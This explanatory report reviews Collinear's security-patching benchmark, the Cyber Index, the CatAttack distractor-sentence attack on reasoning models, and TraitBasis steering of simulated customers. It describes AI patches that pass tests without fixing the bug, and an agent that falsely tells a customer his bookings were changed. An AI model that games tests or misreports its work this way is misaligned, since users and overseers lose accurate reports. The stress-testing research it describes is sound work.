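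Of the benchmark's 100 tasks, 82 were solved by at least one model and 18 by none, while the best model passed only 47 on a typical attempt. Either the models have different strengths or they succeed inconsistently, and Collinear found that performance varied by type of software weakness. A security team might therefore get further by asking several models for a repair, but it would still have to recognize the correct one. That is easy in a benchmark with a ready-made verifier and much harder with a newly discovered flaw.

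Collinear also compared scores with the average cost of an attempt. Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each achieved a score that no other model tested beat at the same or lower cost.

Scores are far higher on another test of the same general skill. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) also tests whether agents can find and patch security bugs, and its top score on 5 November was 80.36%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.31%, at least 29 points higher than any model on CWE-bench, where none exceeded 47%. The two tests may have given the model different tools and settings as well as different tasks. Still, the gap is too large for either score to be a measure of how well AI repairs software in general. The low score on CWE-bench partly reflects a decision to make the tasks hard.

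Collinear has already revised the benchmark. Rajani and co-authors announced the second version on 3 November in *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026), a post on Hugging Face's blog. The stated aims are more coverage, quality and transparency. The September results cover the original 100 tasks, so they are not directly comparable with scores on later versions.

### The Cyber Index

Three weeks after the launch, CWE-bench became part of a ranking that Collinear does not run. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, published its Cyber Index on 25 September to help organizations choose a model for security work. It combines three tests:

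- CWE-Bench-AA, with 120 tasks from Collinear, in which an agent audits a project for a weakness in a described area and then patches it.
- DeepsecBench-AA, from the web-hosting company Vercel, in which an agent searches application code and Artificial Analysis compares its findings with a list that experts have verified.
- CyberGym-E2E-AA, from a research center at Berkeley, with 131 tasks in which an agent finds, reproduces and patches errors in how programs written in C or C++ handle memory.

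Collinear, Vercel, IBM and Nvidia were the first members of the accompanying Cyber Index Alliance. Members advise on the design of the index and may contribute data. IBM and Nvidia gave only advice at the launch, while Collinear and Vercel each supplied a private test.

Collinear's tasks are "held out", or unpublished, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. This is a sensible precaution, although at Hugging Face Rajani had called on companies to share their red-teaming datasets. It also prevents outside researchers from inspecting the tasks. If some of the 18 unsolved tasks had faulty verifiers, their results would look the same as those of tasks that were too hard.

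### Partial repairs

Giving no credit for a partial repair makes sense in security because an attacker needs only one open route. It also guards against a weakness in other tests. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that an AI-written patch can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference. For example, if a program crashes when it receives a name of more than 100 characters, a patch that rejects only the name used in the test will stop that crash, but another long name will still crash the program.

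*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, reports the same pattern in a separate experiment. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, varying the instructions and how much the models could test their own work. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the application behaved. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests but left the cause in place.

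*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for developers, reports that the models succeeded 26.0% of the time when a repair required substantial changes in several places, and that, on average, 53.9% of attempts failed to remove the vulnerability, introduced a new one or did both. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that people checking such patches might spend most of their time rejecting them, and that someone who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch can often write one.

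Wheeler also describes a review, published by the security company Trail of Bits, that disputes how much the experiment shows. Some of the prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and the models used their default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. The review counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, that blocked the attack the researchers supplied. Much of the gap between 26% and 86% arises because blocking one known attack is easier than closing every route. The token task on CWE-bench shows how an agent can do the first without the second. The 1Password figures probably understate what a well-configured agent can do, but the review's figure doesn't show that the repairs were complete.

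All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress, because an agent that closes four routes out of five gets the same zero as one that changes nothing. Rajani emphasizes the benchmark's use by developers deciding what to improve. For them, the separate results for each type of weakness and the records of failed attempts are likely to be more helpful than the overall pass rate.

CWE-bench also leaves out much of a security team's work. The agent has the source code, whereas many organizations depend on commercial software whose code they can't see. In Artificial Analysis's version, the agent receives a description of the area of concern, which makes the search easier than an audit with no leads. None of the tests in the index requires a working attack, and the first version of the index does not cover responding to a break-in.

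Collinear's business is another reason for caution. It sells training environments and data to the developers whose models it ranks, so a benchmark on which every leading model fails more than half the tasks also advertises its products. That doesn't make the results wrong. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which gives buyers a score from a company that doesn't sell the training data, but Collinear still writes the tasks and so decides what counts as a repair. A developer that bought similar environments from Collinear might also gain an advantage on the benchmark, even without seeing the private tasks.

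## Collinear's studies of distracted reasoning models and difficult users

In 2025, Collinear released two studies, CatAttack and TraitBasis, which Rajani wrote with colleagues and James Zou of Stanford University. CatAttack adds distractions to math problems, and TraitBasis changes how simulated customers behave towards an agent. Neither changes the underlying task, so a robust model should do about as well as before.

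### CatAttack

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would make such a model fail on any math problem. The team included three researchers from ServiceNow, a business-software company. Reasoning models write so much that searching on one would have been slow and expensive. The team instead searched on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, then tested the successful sentences on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same developer.

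In the search, GPT-4o added words before or after a question, V3 answered the altered question, and another model compared V3's answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o tried again, up to 20 times. V3 had originally answered 1,618 of the questions correctly, and the search found altered versions of 574 of them (35%) that V3 got wrong. R1 also gave wrong answers to 114 of those 574. But when the researchers checked these by hand, only 60% of the altered questions still had their original meaning, and R1 had made a mistake on about 80% of that group. By those proportions, roughly 55 of the 114 were real failures.

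The researchers then chose three sentences that could be added to any problem. One is advice to save at least 20% of earnings, one is a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and one is the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each sentence to 225 problems from nine sources and tested R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how many times more often each model was wrong with each sentence than without one. The paper's results identify the sentences only by number, so the table's labels assume that the numbers follow the order in which the paper introduces them.

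| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| Fact about cats | 1.0× | 1.24× |
| Question about 175 | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Wrong with at least one of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

These results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer, but R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, an increase of 200%. On 225 problems, that is a rise from about three errors to about ten. The abstract also claims that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in the table that sentence leaves R1's error rate unchanged and raises the smaller model's by about a quarter. heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models* repeated the claim of doubling, and The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* said that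 simple phrases such as the cat fact triple error rates.

The tripling comes from the combined score, which counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences produces a wrong answer, so the model has three chances to fail. If R1 makes random mistakes on 1.5% of attempts and the sentences have no effect, its chance of at least one mistake in three attempts is 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, almost exactly the reported 4.5%. Real mistakes tend to recur on the same hard problems, so chance would probably explain less than this. A fair baseline would also give the model three attempts at the original problem, but Rajeev and colleagues describe theirs only as the random error rate over ten runs per question. The scores for single sentences don't have this problem, and R1 still makes more errors with two of the three, though even a doubling is a change of only three or four problems.

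The added sentences also made many answers longer, and so slower and more expensive to produce. R1's answer more than doubled in length on 16.2% of the altered problems, and the smaller model's did on 32.5%. OpenAI's models were less affected, at 9.9% for o1 and 6.0% for o3-mini, so the researchers' general statement that the method doubles the length at least 16% of the time is true only of the DeepSeek models. Some of these answers would have been longer anyway, because a model's answers to the same question vary in length between attempts.

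The three added sentences may also not all be irrelevant. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the advice about saving added, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625, which is what she would need if she saved 20% of her profit and used the rest to recover the cost. The model apparently treated the advice as part of the problem. In another example, R1 correctly found that the side of a triangle was 61 units long. When the researchers added the question about 175, it wrote seven times as much, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because the problem suggested it. R1's mathematics was bad, but it was misled by a hint rather than distracted. Only the cat fact could not reasonably be connected to a math problem, and it had the least effect on R1. Rajeev and colleagues say that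 people ignore the added sentences when told to solve the problem, but they did not test people.

The final version of the study, presented at the COLM conference in 2025, has a larger test. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, the researchers added the sentences to 1,000 school-level math problems from GSM8K, and some models became up to 700% more likely to answer incorrectly. SafetyNews lists DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 among the models tested. The larger sample improves the study, but a relative increase can sound more serious than it is. For example, a model whose error rate rises from 0.5% to 4% is 700% more likely to fail but still solves 96% of the problems.

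The team also tried some defenses. Weights & Biases reports that telling the model to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Supervised fine-tuning made some models more robust to the sentences they had trained on, but new sentences still caused failures. This finding is more useful than the headline figure because a developer cannot train a model on every irrelevant remark a user might make.

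Evidence on newer models is mostly about other kinds of distraction. In a March 2026 test, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all lost accuracy on a set of 945 school-level problems when each had one extra numerical statement. On the 117 problems whose extra statement was clearly irrelevant, they lost at most 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the examples of Kim's store and the triangle, where the models used information that might have mattered.

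Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, instead scrambled the text of competition problems, for example by reversing the letters of every word, and told the models how to undo it. They avoided adding irrelevant text partly because it can make a problem ambiguous. Leading commercial models did well, but open-weight reasoning models lost up to 55% of their accuracy on average. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a row and graded only the last. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as usual, but Claude Opus 4.6 and all the open-weight models did worse, so enough irrelevant text can still affect some strong models. Neither test used the CatAttack sentences, so it remains unclear how much a single remark about cats would affect the leading models of 2026.

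### How TraitBasis makes a difficult user

Customers can also make an agent's job harder without changing what they want. In τ-Bench, a common test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer while the agent uses tools to look up and change records. The simulated customer follows written instructions on what to ask for and how to behave. Muyu He, Rajani and their co-authors found that a personality set by instructions usually fades during a long conversation. In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), they instead change the model's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer as it processes text. Soumyadeep Bakshi, Rajani's co-founder, is an author of the published version, replacing Meghana Rajeev and Tsach Mackey, who are listed on the preprint (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025).

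The method builds on earlier research that found directions in a model's activations corresponding to personality traits. For impatience, it works as follows:

1. The researchers take four prompts and write two responses to each. Both responses express the same intention, but one is much more impatient.
2. They run every conversation through the model that will play the customer, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they average the activations over all the tokens to get one list of numbers (a vector) per conversation.
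3. They subtract the vector of each calm conversation from that of its impatient partner and average the four differences. The result is a trait vector: P = (1/n) Σ (p_i⁺ − p_i⁻). Here n is the number of pairs, p_i⁺ is the vector for the impatient conversation in pair i, and p_i⁻ is the vector for the calm one.
4. They generate a ten-turn conversation with the vector added at each layer in turn, and five people choose the layer at which the impatience is clearest.
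5. When the model plays a customer, they add the vector to its activations at that layer: h ← h + αP, where h is the current activation and α sets the strength of the trait.

Averaging the differences is meant to remove everything except the trait. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. The impatient conversations average (3, 1), (5, 2), (4, 4) and (4, 1), and their calm partners average (1, 1), (2, 3), (2, 3) and (1, 1). The differences are (2, 0), (3, −1), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Their average is P = (2.5, 0). The changes in the second number, which might reflect accidental differences in wording, cancel out. If the model's activation is h = (1, 2) at some point in its reply, a strength of α = 0.4 changes it to (2, 2), and α = 0.8 changes it to (3, 2), which makes the customer more impatient.

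Traits can also be combined by adding their vectors. If the vector for skepticism were (0, 2), adding 0.4 of the impatience vector and 0.5 of the skepticism vector would change h to (2, 3). The researchers made vectors for impatience, skepticism, confusion and incoherence. One pair of conversations was too few to produce a good vector, and using more than four pairs didn't improve it.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

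He and colleagues compared TraitBasis with three other ways of simulating a customer. One gave GPT-4.1 written instructions. Another fine-tuned Llama on about 13,000 examples covering all four traits. The third used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, with one add-on for each trait. Each method produced 240 conversations, and at least three people and Claude Sonnet 4 judged them in four ways:

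- Realism is an Elo rating from choices between two methods' conversations.
- Fidelity is how often the judge could tell a strong version of a trait from a neutral one.
- Consistency is the share of conversations in which the trait was equally strong in the customer's first four and last four messages.
- Blending is how often the judge correctly identified both traits in a new set of conversations that combined two.

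| Method | Realism, people / Claude | Fidelity, % | Consistency, % | Blending, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraitBasis | 1624 / 1547 | 97.5 / 95.0 | 24.8 / 6.9 | 62.5 / 21.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1561 / 1585 | 95.0 / 95.0 | 5.0 / 2.9 | 51.9 / 54.4 |
| Instructions | 1530 / 1533 | 75.0 / 77.5 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 37.9 / 70.4 |
| LoRA | 1285 / 1334 | 68.8 / 71.3 | 4.5 / 2.0 | – |

According to the human judges, TraitBasis was best on all four measures. The evidence is strongest for the persistence of its traits, which faded in only 22.9% of conversations, compared with 65.7% for full fine-tuning and 94.3% for instructions. Its leads over full fine-tuning in realism and fidelity are much less certain. The realism ratings have margins of error of more than 40 points either way, about two-thirds of the 63-point gap. The fidelity scores, 97.5% and 95%, differ by only two pairs if each method was tested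 on 80, as the percentages suggest. Still, it is impressive that TraitBasis did at least as well with four pairs of conversations as fine-tuning did with thousands of training examples.

A consistency of 24.8% also means that the trait changed strength in about three out of four conversations. In 52.4% it grew stronger. The researchers consider this increase realistic, since a frustrated customer often becomes more frustrated. It is also a drawback for testers, because a customer set to medium impatience may not stay at that level.

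Claude's ratings are the biggest complication. On blended traits, it ranked the three methods in the opposite order from the people. Its 21.7% for TraitBasis is barely better than the one in six expected from picking two of the four traits at random. It also rated full fine-tuning as more realistic than TraitBasis. He and colleagues think Claude gave higher ratings to conversations containing obvious keywords, and they treat the human ratings as correct. That is reasonable when the question is how a customer seems to people, and it fits the labelling study from Rajani's time at Hugging Face, in which GPT-4 often disagreed with people about individual answers. But it also means Collinear can't yet use this kind of automatic judge to check that its blended customers behave as intended.

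The blends were also less balanced than the overall score suggests. When TraitBasis combined impatience with incoherence, people noticed the impatience in 95% of conversations and the incoherence in 42.5%. With instructions alone, they noticed the incoherence in only 2.5%.

The researchers repeated three of the comparisons with another small model, Qwen3-8B, playing the customer. TraitBasis still beat full fine-tuning on all three, but traits faded in 62.6% of its conversations, compared with 72.6% for fine-tuning. The method lost most of the stability that had been its main advantage on Llama.

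### What happened to the agents

To test agents, He and colleagues used these customers in τ-Trait, their extended version of τ-Bench, which is now public. It keeps the airline and retail tasks and adds 35 in telecom and telehealth. The table gives the average change in each agent's success rate across the four traits, compared with ordinary simulated customers.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
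|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −20.4% | −39.6% | −19.9% |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7% | −30.0% | −12.2% |
| GPT-4o | −5.7% | −28.1% | −12.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2% | −2.1% | −5.5% |

Average success rates fell in every case, but by widely varying amounts. GPT-5 lost the most in all three groups, and its success rate with impatient retail customers fell by 62.6%. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, hardly changed in retail and did very slightly better with skeptical customers there. No trait was the hardest for every agent or every kind of task, so a developer would learn little about one agent from another's results, or about telecom customers from a test on airline passengers. All four agents date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores are now mainly evidence that the test can find weaknesses.

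The smaller losses may not be meaningful. The researchers ran each task three times to reduce random variation, but 35 tasks is a small sample for two industries. Changing the model that plays an ordinary customer can also affect scores as much as adding a trait. GPT-4o, as the agent, completed 44% of telecom tasks when GPT-4o also played the customer and 55% when Llama did. In the airline tasks, the same change raised its score from 35.2% to 40%. If the percentages in the table are relative changes, GPT-4o's 5.7% airline loss is only about 2 points, less than half of that 4.8-point gain. GPT-5's losses are much larger and harder to explain as noise.

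He and colleagues also had the steered model rewrite 200 tasks from another benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in the style of each trait. GPT-4o's success rate fell by an average of 55.9% and Kimi K2's by 66.3%. Both drops are larger than any average drop in τ-Trait, but they are a fair measure of the agents only if the steered model, which is small, kept every detail the agent needs. For example, no agent could complete a task if the incoherent version of the request left out a necessary date.

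The same doubt applies to τ-Trait, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer wants to move all his business-class flight bookings to economy, and his instructions describe him as a bit angry but willing to cooperate. With the ordinary simulated customer, Kimi K2 found the five bookings that needed changing and succeeded. The skeptical version of the customer gave his user ID, but complained about having to provide his reservation numbers and said he would cooperate only with the ID. Kimi K2 then submitted a change to one booking with the cabin still set to business, told him it was now economy and reported a saving of $6,594, after which the customer ended the conversation.

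The agent made a serious mistake, and it might have found the other bookings from the user ID, as it had before. The researchers say the customer would have given more information if the agent had persisted, and they call this lack of persistence a common failure. But the customer also departed from his instructions by refusing to cooperate, and he left before the agent had dealt with all his bookings. Real customers do this too, so the test is still useful. The drop in success reflects both the agent's mistakes and the customer's failure to supply what the task requires, and an agent shouldn't lose points for the customer's failure. Having skilled people serve the same simulated customers would show how many of the tasks can still be done.
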